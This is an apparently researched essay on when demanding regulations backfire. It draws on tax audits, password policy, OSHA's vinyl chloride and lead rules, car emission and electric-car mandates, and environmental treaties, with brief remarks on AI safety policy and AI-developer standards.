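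Research on taxes gives some sense of how punishment affects honest people. *Using “responsive regulation” to reduce tax base erosion* (Alm, Gerbrands and Kirchler, 2022) reviews several studies. In one, people who considered a punishment disproportionate came to think worse of the authorities and of taxes in general. In another, honest people who had been falsely punished became likely to lie later. A third found that audits strongly deterred taxpayers whose returns needed correcting, but that taxpayers whose returns were left unchanged complied less afterward.

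Resentment at a needless audit could explain the last result, but people may also have calculated that another audit was unlikely soon. Other experiments reviewed by Alm and colleagues suggest that people who have just been audited think they are safe for a while. An agency would need a different remedy for each problem. Better explanations might reduce resentment, while unpredictable repeat audits would give people less reason to feel safe.

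### The compliance budget

Rules that are each reasonable can still be too much together. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the effort of complying against the benefits, and they might judge both differently from the security department. The researchers concluded that people will tolerate only a limited amount of total effort, their "budget", and begin to comply less once it runs out. Each new requirement uses up some of that budget.

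Suppose an employee will put up with ten minutes of security work a day and already does nine. The company adds a three-minute check enforced by software. To save time, the employee stops encrypting files before emailing them to clients. Nobody monitors encryption, so it is the easiest task to skip unnoticed, but it may also be the most important one. The company's records show perfect compliance with the new check, while its clients' data are less safe than before.

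The idea gives companies a reason to remove old requirements when they add new ones, and to save employees' patience for the rules that matter most. But we can't tell from 17 interviews how large the budget is, or whether most employees have one. The idea also doesn't imply that threats are useless, although *“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) criticises security policies that rely on prohibitions and sanctions.

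### What strict password rules led people to do

In the early 2000s, guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, helped to popularise rules requiring people to mix capital and small letters, digits and symbols in their passwords, and to change them every few months.

The mixture would make passwords very hard to guess if people chose the characters at random. Eight random characters from the 95 on a standard keyboard allow about 6.6 quadrillion possibilities. But most people pick a familiar word, capitalise the first letter and add a digit and a symbol at the end. An attacker who tries 50,000 common words in this pattern, with ten digits and ten popular symbols, needs only 5 million guesses.

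That is still 100 times as many guesses as the bare words would take. For somebody who would otherwise have chosen "dragon", the rule helps less than intended, because "Dragon1!" is only a little better. The rule backfires for somebody who would have used four random words but gives up and types "Dragon1!" when the system rejects them for being all lowercase. Four words drawn from a list of 7,776 allow about 3.7 quadrillion combinations, so the rule has replaced a strong password with a weak one.

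Regular password expiry had a similar problem. Many people changed their passwords as little as they could, such as from "Dragon1!" to "Dragon2!". In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Zhang, Monrose and Reiter studied old accounts at the University of North Carolina and found that one password often let them work out the next. Forced changes therefore did little to shut out a thief who already had the old password.

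NIST reversed its password advice in 2017. Its new guidance, SP 800-63B, said that organisations should not require particular mixtures of characters or routine changes, though they still had to force a change if there was evidence that someone had stolen a password. Bill Burr, who wrote the original advice, told the *Wall Street Journal* that year that he regretted much of it. In 2025, NIST went further and prohibited both practices for services that follow the guidance.

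The new guidance is stricter in other ways. Services must check each new password against a list of common and stolen ones, and since 2025 a password used without a second form of identification must have at least 15 characters. NIST dropped the demands that people met with predictable tricks and gave more of the work to software. The change reflects what experts had learned about how people choose passwords, but it would be stronger evidence if someone had also measured whether thieves broke into fewer accounts.

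### A minimum that costs nothing

With passwords, it is hard to separate resentment from ordinary laziness. An experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) separates them better. One player, the agent, starts with 120 points, and the other, the principal, starts with none. The agent decides how many points to give up, and the principal receives double that number. Before the agent decides, the principal can either impose a minimum, set at 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the group, or leave the agent free to choose.

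A minimum of 10 doesn't constrain an agent who was going to give 15 anyway, so if that agent gives less once the minimum is imposed, the agent must be reacting to the minimum itself. Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust.

In the experiment, the smaller minimums left principals worse off than trust did, but the largest did not. Suppose, for example, that an agent would freely give 15 points but gives only the minimum when controlled. The principal receives 30 points with no minimum, 10 with a minimum of 5, 20 with a minimum of 10 and 40 with a minimum of 20. As in the model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak requirement can be worse than none while a strong one helps. A regulator who took the experiment literally would either trust firms completely or demand a lot.

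Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times and largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist, but usually found them too small to outweigh the benefits of control. FORRT's replication database lists the result as mixed in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*. In another experiment, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both players, so people may object less to a limit that doesn't single them out.

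### Can anyone tell whether a rule is really unreasonable?

Firms have as much reason to call a costly rule unreasonable as to call it impossible. Researchers usually learn what people think of a rule by asking them, often after those people have paid to comply with it or broken it. Someone who broke a rule has a motive to call it silly, so a link between resentment and violations doesn't show which came first.

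A regulator can make the claim harder to fake by asking for an alternative. The smelter's safety director said he could spend $60,000 on better protection elsewhere. An agency could ask him to name the hazards, show how much the money would reduce them, and commit to spending it. A firm that only wanted to save the money would have little to offer. However, this takes time and expertise. OSHA's usual exemption also would not have helped the director much, because it required equivalent protection from the same hazard.

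It is also unclear how far the evidence from laboratories and offices applies to large companies. Players in an experiment risk small sums and have no shareholders. A company can hire full-time compliance staff, who won't lose patience with the work as an office worker might. Its directors may accept a rule they dislike because customers or investors expect them to, and penalties can change a firm's behaviour even if its managers feel insulted.

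But a company's directors don't do most of the safety work themselves. Ayres and Braithwaite quote a regulator who had to prepare for the worst with "Fred" but could work things out with "Harry", at the same firm. At an AI developer, engineers run the tests and write the reports. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has described staff meeting the letter of a safety policy. Engineers who think a required test is pointless can run it exactly as written and look no further, even if they suspect the model has a problem the test would miss.

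## When have demanding rules worked, and what set them apart?

Managers who call a rule pointless or impossible are sometimes wrong. Companies met several of the strictest American safety rules after saying that nobody could. Some of these were technology-forcing rules, which require performance that no available technology yet delivers. Regulators would probably have achieved less if they had required only what companies said they could do.

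### Vinyl chloride

In January 1974, the chemical company B. F. Goodrich told the government that several workers at its plastics factory in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer. Four workers there had died of it within five years, when the whole country averaged about 21 such deaths a year, according to Page and Munsing in *Occupational Health and the Federal Government*. The workers had breathed vinyl chloride, a gas used to make the plastic PVC.

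At the time, OSHA allowed 500 parts of vinyl chloride per million parts of air (ppm). In April it cut the limit to 50 ppm as an emergency measure. Within days, a laboratory working for the industry's trade association reported the same cancer in mice that had breathed 50 ppm. In May, OSHA proposed to allow no detectable vinyl chloride, which meant about 1 ppm with the instruments of the time.

The industry predicted that the rule would ruin it. In March, the Manufacturing Chemists' Association had said that a limit below 50 ppm would mean "liquidation of a major industry", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects such predictions. At OSHA's hearings that summer, a representative of Hooker Chemical forecast at least 50,000 lost jobs. A vice-president of Tenneco had called the proposal "unrealistic and impossible", and expected that reaching even five times the proposed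 limit would take two to three years and cost at least $10 million (Rolman, 1974, *Vinyl Chloride Coasts On Safety Seen High*). The industry also warned that 2.2 million jobs would disappear if the manufacture of vinyl chloride products shut down completely, which the rule would cause only if no company could comply.

Manufacturers proposed a milder rule. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the ceiling for PVC plants would start at 40 ppm and come down over about two years, and a separate ceiling for plants making vinyl chloride gas would reach 10 ppm by 1977.

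OSHA's own consultant, Foster D. Snell, partly agreed with the manufacturers. Snell thought plants making vinyl chloride could reach an average of 2–5 ppm and PVC plants 10–15 ppm, and that anything lower was uncertain or infeasible. It expected the price of vinyl chloride to rise by 4% at 2–5 ppm, but by 72% if plants had to reach the undetectable level. These estimates appear in the Second Circuit's 1975 ruling on the rule, *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*.

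In October, OSHA set the limit at 1 ppm anyway, averaged over an eight-hour shift, with brief peaks of up to 5 ppm allowed. According to OSHA's *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974), there was no evidence that any manufacturer had reached 1 ppm, and all forecasts of what was feasible were "essentially conjectural". But OSHA knew that Goodrich had cut average levels in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within a few months.

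The rule also gave companies some flexibility. They had to use engineering and better working methods as far as feasible, but where these weren't enough, they could protect workers with respirators. Well over 95% of exposed workers made finished goods from PVC, and nearly all of their employers could already reach 1 ppm. The limit was hard to meet mainly for the 21 companies that ran the 37 PVC plants and the even smaller number that made the gas.

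The manufacturers sued and lost in January 1975. Unlike the EPA with asbestos, OSHA didn't have to choose the least burdensome remedy. The Second Circuit told the companies that they needed "more faith in their own technological potentialities", since they had also predicted that they couldn't meet the 50 ppm limit and then improved greatly within weeks. But the Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, a commentary of the time, said the judges dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply.

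The companies complied within about 18 months, although OSHA had allowed up to seven years, according to *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress. They spent $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of the $1 billion that OSHA's consultant had forecast. They mostly used methods discussed at the hearings, such as sealing leaks, improving ventilation and redesigning reactors, but within a year a company had also brought to market a process that stripped leftover vinyl chloride out of the plastic. New production methods raised productivity and largely ended the job of cleaning reactors by hand, which had exposed workers to some of the highest levels of vinyl chloride. The developers of these methods earned money by licensing them to others.

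Sealing leaks also saved material. Tenneco's vice-president had said the industry was losing 5% of its product. At 1974 prices, 5% of the country's annual vinyl chloride output was worth about $19 million.

Compliance may have been less complete than the congressional study suggests. A survey of ten plants for NIOSH, the government's occupational health institute, found that some operators, loaders and laboratory technicians were breathing more than 1 ppm. The congressional study also didn't estimate how many cancers the rule prevented. Still, the case is unusual because we know what the milder alternative was. Under the industry's plan, exposures of 10 ppm would have been legal in plants making vinyl chloride in 1977, when companies had already largely met the 1 ppm limit. Fear of lawsuits might have led companies to do better than their plan required, but nothing suggests that the 1 ppm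 limit made workers less safe than a 10 ppm limit would have.

### Cars and the catalytic converter

The Clean Air Act of 1970 is probably the most famous technology-forcing law in American history, according to Equitable Growth (2016), a research organisation in Washington. Congress required carmakers to cut new cars' emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. Legislators knew that the technology to do this did not yet exist, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, published by MECA, the trade association for companies that make emission controls.

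Some people in the car industry welcomed the law. Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, supported it because buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars, according to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*. A carmaker that added an expensive device on its own would have lost customers to its rivals, but the law applied the same requirement to all of them.

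*Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) examines the law's history, which is full of delays. Carmakers asked for more time, the EPA refused, and in 1973 an appeals court ordered the agency to reconsider. The EPA then granted a one-year delay, but it set interim limits for 1975 that were strict enough that most carmakers installed catalytic converters, which turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. More extensions followed. In 1977, Congress postponed the full hydrocarbon cut to 1980 and the carbon monoxide cut to 1981, and weakened the limit on nitrogen oxides.

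Despite the delays, manufacturers introduced converters for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in 1975, and converters that also removed nitrogen oxides in 1981, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). The Act let them use any technology. Lead in petrol ruins converters, so the EPA required cars with converters to use unleaded petrol. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* explains that this requirement began the phase-down of lead, a poison that the 90% cuts had not covered.

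Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues find in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that new American vehicles emit over 99% less air pollution per mile than new vehicles did in 1967, when standards began. Later rules account for part of that fall, so the 1970 law can't be credited with all of it.

A strict law that carmakers meet five years late can still reduce emissions more than a milder one they meet on time, if it requires a much deeper cut and survives the delay. Suppose Congress had asked for a 50% cut in 1975 and never tightened it. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the actual law achieved nothing until 1980 and then the full 90%. If carmakers sold the same number of cars each year, the combined emissions of all cars sold since 1975 would have been higher under the strict law at first, but lower from the 1986 model year onwards. In reality, most cars had converters from 1975, so the strict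 law moved ahead sooner.

The rule might not have survived, partly because its penalty was so severe. A company could not legally sell a car that failed the test, and it risked a fine of up to $10,000 for each one, however narrowly the car missed the limit. Applying that penalty to the whole industry would have closed some of the country's largest employers, so the government had good reason to give way. But a carmaker that counted on delay took a risk. General Motors was developing converters, and Honda had built an engine that met the original 1975 limits without one. If the government had held firm, an unprepared company would have had no new cars it could legally sell.

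The same companies delayed another technology-forcing rule for much longer. In 1969, the Department of Transportation moved to require airbags or other protection that worked without any action by the driver, and it soon set deadlines of 1973 and 1974. (The seat-belt interlock was a stopgap while that dispute continued.) Airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the two rules and argues that how a government implements such a policy strongly affects whether the technology develops and spreads. One plausible difference is who could change the deadline. Congress had written the emission cuts into law, so carmakers needed a court or a new law for a long delay. An agency had set the airbag rule, and successive administrations postponed or rewrote it.

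### California's electric cars

In 1990, California's air regulator adopted a zero-emission vehicle mandate, which required 2% of the cars each large carmaker sold in the state to produce no exhaust emissions starting in 1998. The share would rise to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery-powered cars, and the batteries of the time were heavy, expensive and quick to run down.

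Carmakers lobbied hard against the mandate. In 1996, the regulator dropped the targets for the years before 2003 in return for promises to put a modest number of electric cars on the road. It later let companies earn partial credit for hybrids and very clean petrol cars. General Motors and DaimlerChrysler sued anyway, and in 2002 a federal judge temporarily blocked the rule. General Motors took back most of the electric cars it had leased and crushed them. In 2003, when electric cars should have reached 10% of sales, the mandate looked like a failure.

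But California kept revising the mandate instead of repealing it. *Car manufacturers' changing political strategies on the ZEV mandate* (Wesseling et al., 2014) found that the large carmakers' lobbying became less defensive over the years. The rule also gave some companies a financial interest in keeping it, because carmakers that sold more zero-emission cars than required could sell credits to those that sold too few. In early 2013, Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, about $11 million. It earned about $68 million from these credits that quarter.

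It is hard to say how much the mandate did for electric cars. The lithium batteries that made them practical came from consumer electronics, and governments elsewhere also spent heavily to promote the cars. The mandate probably helped by keeping some carmakers working on the technology and by giving Tesla income at a difficult time.

A milder demand in 1990, perhaps for hybrids, might have cleaned the air sooner. California got some of those cleaner cars anyway, because companies built them to earn partial credit. The mandate fell far short of its original targets, but there is no good evidence that it backfired.

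### How accurate are forecasts of cost?

The Office of Technology Assessment compared forecasts with outcomes for eight OSHA rules to see how common errors like the vinyl chloride forecast were. For some rules, it looked at only one of the affected industries. The table shows the five health rules, and the figures within each row are in the same year's dollars.

| Rule | Forecast cost | Actual cost | Main reason for the difference |
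|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride (1974) | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Compliance was easier than expected |
| Cotton dust, textile mills (1978) | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Mills were replacing old machinery |
| Lead, smelters recycling scrap (1978) | $150 million in equipment | At most $20 million | Most smelters never met the limit |
| Ethylene oxide, hospitals (1984) | $24 million a year | Somewhat more | Many hospitals did more than the rule required |
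| Formaldehyde, metal foundries (1987) | $11 million a year | $6 million a year | Foundries switched to cleaner resins |

OSHA tended to assume that firms would add fans and enclosures to their existing equipment. Textile mills, under pressure from foreign competitors, instead bought modern machines that worked faster and produced less dust. The share of textile workers with crippling lung disease fell from 20% to about 1%.

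A rule's low cost doesn't always mean it worked, as the lead rule shows. It cut the limit for lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50, and gave smelters that recycle lead five years to comply. OSHA was relying partly on a new type of smelter, but the only American company recycling lead that way went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. Lead prices collapsed, inspectors tolerated slow progress, and in 1994 most plants were still above even the old limit. Workers still ended up with much less lead in their blood, because of respirators, better hygiene and less lead in the environment generally.

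A milder limit was also possible for lead. Most people involved agreed that conventional equipment could bring the majority of plants down to 100 micrograms, at an estimated cost of $34 million in 1976 dollars. Smelter owners might have invested in meeting a limit they thought they could reach. If so, the stricter limit backfired by leaving the air dirtier than the milder one would have. But given falling prices and lenient inspectors, the owners might have ignored a limit of 100 as well.

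A rule on metal-stamping presses may also have backfired. In 1988, OSHA allowed factories to start these presses with an electronic sensor, which had improved productivity and safety in Western Europe, but required an outside organisation to certify each system. No organisation volunteered, because the work would have exposed it to lawsuits for little profit. By 1994, American factories had hardly used the technology. A less demanding condition might have made the presses safer, although other protective devices were already becoming more common.

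These eight rules aren't a representative sample. The Office of Technology Assessment deliberately included several of the most controversial and expensive ones, which makes the low costs more impressive. But OSHA had judged each rule feasible before issuing it. Demands that looked infeasible never became rules, so nobody can check what they would have cost.

In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) looked at a wider set of 25 environmental and workplace rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 12 and underestimated it for 6. But the overestimates often occurred because the rules achieved less than expected. Suppose a regulator expects firms to remove 100 tonnes of pollution at $10 a tonne, and they remove only 60 at that price. The total cost is $600 instead of $1,000, though nobody has found a cheaper method. For the EPA and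 OSHA rules, regulators underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they overestimated it.

Forecasters consistently overestimated the cost per unit of rules that used economic incentives. Under one such rule, power companies could trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, so those that could cut emissions cheaply made more of the cuts. Some early industry estimates were as high as $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s permits sold for about $150.

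Harrington and colleagues also ask why public construction projects so often cost more than expected if new technology keeps making regulation cheaper than expected. Incentives may be part of the answer. A company facing regulation usually gains from a high early estimate, but an agency and its contractors don't, because they both want their project to go ahead. The same company might therefore exaggerate the cost of a safety rule it opposes but understate the cost of making a product safe when it wants permission to sell that product.

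### What a claim of impossibility is worth

Industry representatives argued that six of the eight OSHA rules would be unworkable. In five of those cases, the firms in the study then complied without great difficulty. Companies make this claim about nearly every expensive rule, so regulators can learn little from it, even if it is occasionally true.

OSHA's reasoning was also a poor guide to which rules would work. For both vinyl chloride and lead, the agency admitted that plants couldn't meet the limit immediately and predicted that new technology would help. It was right about vinyl chloride and wrong about lead, so regulators need more specific evidence than a general confidence in innovation.

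Some of that evidence was available at the time. Goodrich had cut its vinyl chloride levels by about two-thirds in a few months, and many plants had not yet tried known remedies, such as cleaning reactors by machine. The lead limit depended more on equipment that was not yet commercially proven. A regulator can therefore ask how quickly the best firms are improving and which known methods they haven't tried. It can also ask suppliers, who have reason to know about solutions but also to exaggerate how well they work.

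A regulator also needs to know whether firms can afford the change. The drop in lead prices was hard to predict, but OSHA already knew that most smelters could not pass much of the cost on to customers. It also underestimated the combined burden of its rule and the EPA's, which applied to the same plants at about the same time.

A mistaken demand does less damage if the rule includes a fallback. A vinyl chloride plant could still protect its workers with respirators if engineers couldn't get exposure down to 1 ppm, and the smelters that missed the lead limit used respirators too. Without a fallback, when firms can't comply, the regulator has to choose between closing them and giving up the protection.

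### Inspections and fines

The chance of being fined can change behaviour even at firms that are never fined. Some of the best evidence comes from American pulp and paper mills, which release waste into rivers under permits that limit the amount. Shimshack and Ward, in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005), found that when a state's regulator fined one mill, violations also fell sharply at other mills in that state, which had learned that the regulator was willing to impose fines.

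A fine can influence every firm that hears about it, even if it looks trivial when averaged over every recorded violation. This may explain part of the Harrington paradox. It also means a regulator may be able to enforce a stricter standard with fewer extra fines than the earlier worked example implied.

Fines can even affect firms that already comply. In *Enforcement and over-compliance* (2008), Shimshack and Ward found that mills with discharges well below their limits often reduced them further after the regulator fined someone else. This makes sense if a mill can't control its discharges perfectly. If they vary by up to 20% above or below its target, a mill that aims for 90% of the limit will sometimes exceed it, while one that aims for 80% never will. When fines seem more likely, the mill has a reason to aim lower, so it pollutes less even in months when it would have complied anyway.

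Gray and Shimshack reviewed this kind of research in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (2011) and concluded that inspections and penalties generally reduce violations, both at the firms regulators target and at other firms.

Mills report their own discharges, so some of the reported improvement may not be real, as could have happened at the Chinese power plants. These studies also don't test a tighter limit. But they show that weak compliance can be a reason to try better enforcement before relaxing a rule.

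### Five conditions

A demanding rule may work better when firms don't control the measurement, penalties grow with the violation, there is a technically feasible way to comply, firms have time to adapt, and rivals or suppliers gain from the rule. These five conditions are inferred from a few selected successful rules, some of them famous because they succeeded. The table compares the cases on each condition.

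| Case | Independent measurement | Growing penalties | Feasible path | Time to adapt | Others who gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride | Partly: firms measured, inspectors could check | Only for each day of delay | Mostly | Yes | Licensors of new processes |
| Cotton dust | Partly, as above | As above | Yes | Yes | Makers of modern machinery |
| Lead smelters | Partly, as above | As above | Doubtful | Five years, not enough | Few |
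| 1970 car standards | Yes, but in a laboratory | No, the same for any miss | Partly | Yes, after extensions | Converter makers, Honda |
| Airbags | Disputed at first | No | Partly | Yes, after long delays | Airbag makers |
| California's electric cars | Yes, sales are easy to count | Yes, for each missing car | Not at first | Yes, after postponements | Tesla, much later |

The same agency enforced the vinyl chloride and lead rules under the same law, so measurement and penalties can't easily explain why one succeeded and the other didn't. The clearest differences are the technical path to compliance and the firms' finances. California had the best measurement and penalties in the table, but its mandate still stalled until batteries improved. In these cases, a feasible technical path seems to have mattered most.

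That conclusion benefits from hindsight, because we can be surest that a path is feasible after somebody has followed it. In 1974, OSHA's own consultant would have judged 1 ppm infeasible. Measurement could also matter more than the table suggests, since Volkswagen had a technical path to cleaner diesels but cheated on the laboratory test instead.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, uses early laws about steamboats, food and cars to argue that rules for new technologies succeed only with technical expertise, centralised oversight and ways to adapt. The airbag rule suggests that rules may also need lasting political support to succeed. Airbag makers stood to gain and carmakers had years to prepare, but the requirement still took more than two decades to reach every new car.

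## What happens when the parties are free to leave?

Countries can refuse to sign a treaty, and most treaties let members withdraw after giving notice. A company can drop a voluntary label or pledge even more easily, including a pledge to pause AI development. By contrast, plastics manufacturers could fight OSHA's vinyl chloride limit in court, but they couldn't opt out of it and keep making PVC in the United States. Anyone drafting a treaty or voluntary standard therefore has to consider who would refuse to join, or leave, if it required more.

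Political scientists use the phrase "depth versus participation" for the tension between how much an agreement requires of its members and how many join. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, the economist Scott Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental agreements would have either many members who promised very little or a few who promised a lot.

### Easy music

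Countries comply with most treaties, usually without the threat of punishment. By the early 1990s, some scholars had concluded that enforcement hardly mattered, and that most violations came from vague wording or a lack of money and staff. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that countries may comply because they sign treaties that require little. In their example, a school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

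Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. Several famous agreements were shallow by this measure. SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%.

In a simple model of why deep treaties are rare, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. The deeper the cut, the more each can gain by cheating. A 5% cut will hold if the other country would retaliate for two periods after a violation, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Countries that won't accept strong penalties therefore have to settle for shallower cooperation.

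Oil tankers complied better with pollution rules after the rules became more expensive to follow. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged several times as much oil at sea as the rules allowed. A new agreement in 1978 required many ships to carry ballast water in separate tanks, which left less room for cargo. Compliance was almost perfect, largely because ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. An owner couldn't avoid this by registering the ship in a country outside the agreement, because the ship still needed to use those ports.

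Downs and colleagues chose their cases as counterexamples, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. They wrote "We do not know" about whether countries must choose between solving a problem aggressively and including everyone.

### Nine countries with a shared problem

If all members do the same amount, the total effort under an agreement is the number of members multiplied by the effort of each. In *Modesty May Pay!*, Finus and Maus (2008) argue that modest targets can attract enough extra members to make a treaty more successful. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) gives a version of their model simple enough to work through by hand.

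Suppose nine identical countries share a pollution problem. Each unit of effort by one country gives every other country a benefit of 1, and a country that makes x units of effort loses x²/2. Countries that join an agreement set a target together, and those outside it do nothing.

If three countries join and choose the target that is best for them as a group, each makes 2 units of effort, for a total of 6. If a fourth joined, the best target would rise to 3 units each. Each member would gain 9 from the others' effort and lose 4.5 through its own, for a net gain of 4.5. But a country that left would still gain 6 from the remaining three and lose nothing, so the treaty can't grow beyond three members.

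Now suppose the members agree to do only a quarter of what would be best for the group. With all nine taking part, that is again 2 units each. Each member gains 16 and loses 2, for a net gain of 14. If one left, the other eight would cut back to 1.75 units each, and its net gain would still be 14, so it has no reason to leave. If all nine stay, total effort is 18 units.

| Target, as a share of what is best for the members | Members | Effort of each | Total effort |
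|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Half | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| A quarter | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| A tenth | 9 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| A twentieth | 9 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

The most ambitious target backfires here. It draws only three members and produces a third of the effort that a target set at a quarter of the ideal does. Once all nine countries have joined, weakening the target further only reduces effort. Below a twelfth of the ideal, the nine-member treaty produces less effort than the three-member one.

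A country stays in the treaty only because the other eight members would do less if it left. If they kept making 2 units each, the leaver would get 16 instead of 14, and the treaty would unravel.

Some countries may also join no matter how demanding the treaty is, perhaps because their voters insist. If six of the nine would, a fully ambitious treaty produces 5 units of effort from each, or 30 in total, compared with 18 from the modest treaty. Harstad accordingly finds that a broad, shallow agreement is better only when there are many more countries worth attracting and few that would join a demanding one anyway.

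Other models also give qualified support for modest treaties. Barrett (2002), in *Consensus Treaties*, argues that countries will often do better to choose the best target they will all accept. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, an earlier version of the argument, warns that countries starting without a treaty might settle for a modest one that is worse than the ambitious one they could have had. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the trade-off can disappear if members don't all have to adopt the same policy. A treaty could then require more of willing members without driving reluctant ones away.

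The total also matters less if a single outsider can do most of the damage. A treaty on superintelligent AI might achieve little if it covered every developer except the most reckless one.

### A test on 211 treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the idea on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded whether each had specific numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement, aid for members or a way to settle disputes, and counted how many countries had ratified it by 2006. They adjusted for each agreement's age and subject.

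| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No clear difference |
| Enforcement | No clear difference |
| A way to settle disputes | 29% more |
| Aid for all members | 79% more |
| Aid for developing countries | More than seven times as many |

If setting targets causes a treaty to lose 30% of its members, each remaining member has to do 43% more to make up for the loss, assuming all members matter equally. That may not be difficult when the alternative is a treaty with no measurable obligation. This therefore looks more like a shortfall than a backfire, although the study counted ratifications and didn't measure pollution. The 30% estimate is also uncertain, since the paper's standard error implies a range from 4% to 49%.

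The findings on monitoring and enforcement are encouraging for anyone who wants a strong treaty, but the evidence is weak. The data can't rule out that these provisions reduce ratifications by about a fifth. Bernauer and colleagues also acknowledge that many enforcement clauses may not be enforced in practice, in which case countries would have no reason to fear them. In another study, covering 162 countries and 220 treaties, two of the same researchers, Spilker and Koubi, found that "hard" treaties did deter ratification.

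A larger problem is that the study begins after negotiations end. Negotiators may already have removed whatever would have kept countries away, and the most ambitious proposals may never have become treaties. For this reason, Bernauer and colleagues think they have probably underestimated how much specific targets deter countries from joining. The estimated effect of aid could be misleading too, because negotiators are most likely to offer it when they want poor countries to join.

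Still, aid probably explains part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It combined specific targets, monitoring and enforcement with a fund for developing countries, and nearly every country joined. It also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

### Japan and the whaling ban

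In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to cut commercial whaling quotas to zero from the 1985–86 season. Earlier quotas had failed badly, with Soviet fleets secretly killing around 180,000 more whales than they reported.

Members of the International Whaling Commission could exempt themselves from its ban on commercial whaling by objecting in time, as Norway did. Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then kept hunting under an exemption for scientific research. In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme didn't qualify for the exemption. Japan started a revised programme the following year, then left the commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

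When Japan left the commission, it also stopped hunting in the Antarctic and confined its whalers to its own waters. Its last research programmes had allowed about 640 whales a year, and its first full-year commercial quota was below 400. So although Japan would probably have stayed if the commission had allowed limited commercial hunting, its departure is weaker support for milder rules than it first appears. Worldwide, whalers killed tens of thousands of large whales a year in the 1960s, compared with roughly one or two thousand in recent years. The ban doesn't account for all of that decline, since whales had become scarce and demand for whale products had fallen. Even so, the ban seems at worst to have fallen short of its aim rather than backfired.

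The commission also grew after it adopted the ban, from about 40 members in 1982 to 89 when Japan announced its departure. Many of the new members had no whaling industry, so they gave up little by joining, and both sides recruited allies for their votes. The number of members can therefore be misleading if the countries that do the harm are free to leave.

### A rival label for wood

Companies that dislike a voluntary standard can write their own. In 1993, environmental groups, timber traders and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which labels wood from forests that meet its standards. The following year, the main American forest industry association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which at first let companies report on their own compliance, while the FSC required independent audits. In 1999, European forest owners launched another alternative, now called PEFC,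 which endorses national schemes and later added the American one. Schemes under PEFC now cover considerably more forest than the FSC does.

A weaker rival label can do more damage than a refusal to join. If shoppers can't tell the two labels apart, companies that meet the weaker standard get much of the same reward, so companies have less reason to meet the stricter one.

The competition also made the weaker label stricter. Campaigners pressed retailers to favour FSC wood, and in 1999 Home Depot, the largest American home improvement chain, promised to prefer certified products. The industry programme added independent audits and later separated from the trade association. As a result, some companies that would never have met the FSC's standards accepted some outside checking.

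A milder FSC might have prevented the split, but its label was valuable partly because environmental groups endorsed it, and they might have left if the standards had been weaker. We also can't observe how well companies would have managed their forests under a single, milder label. AI developers could likewise set up an easier standard of their own, so their customers would need a way to tell the standards apart.

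### From Kyoto to Paris

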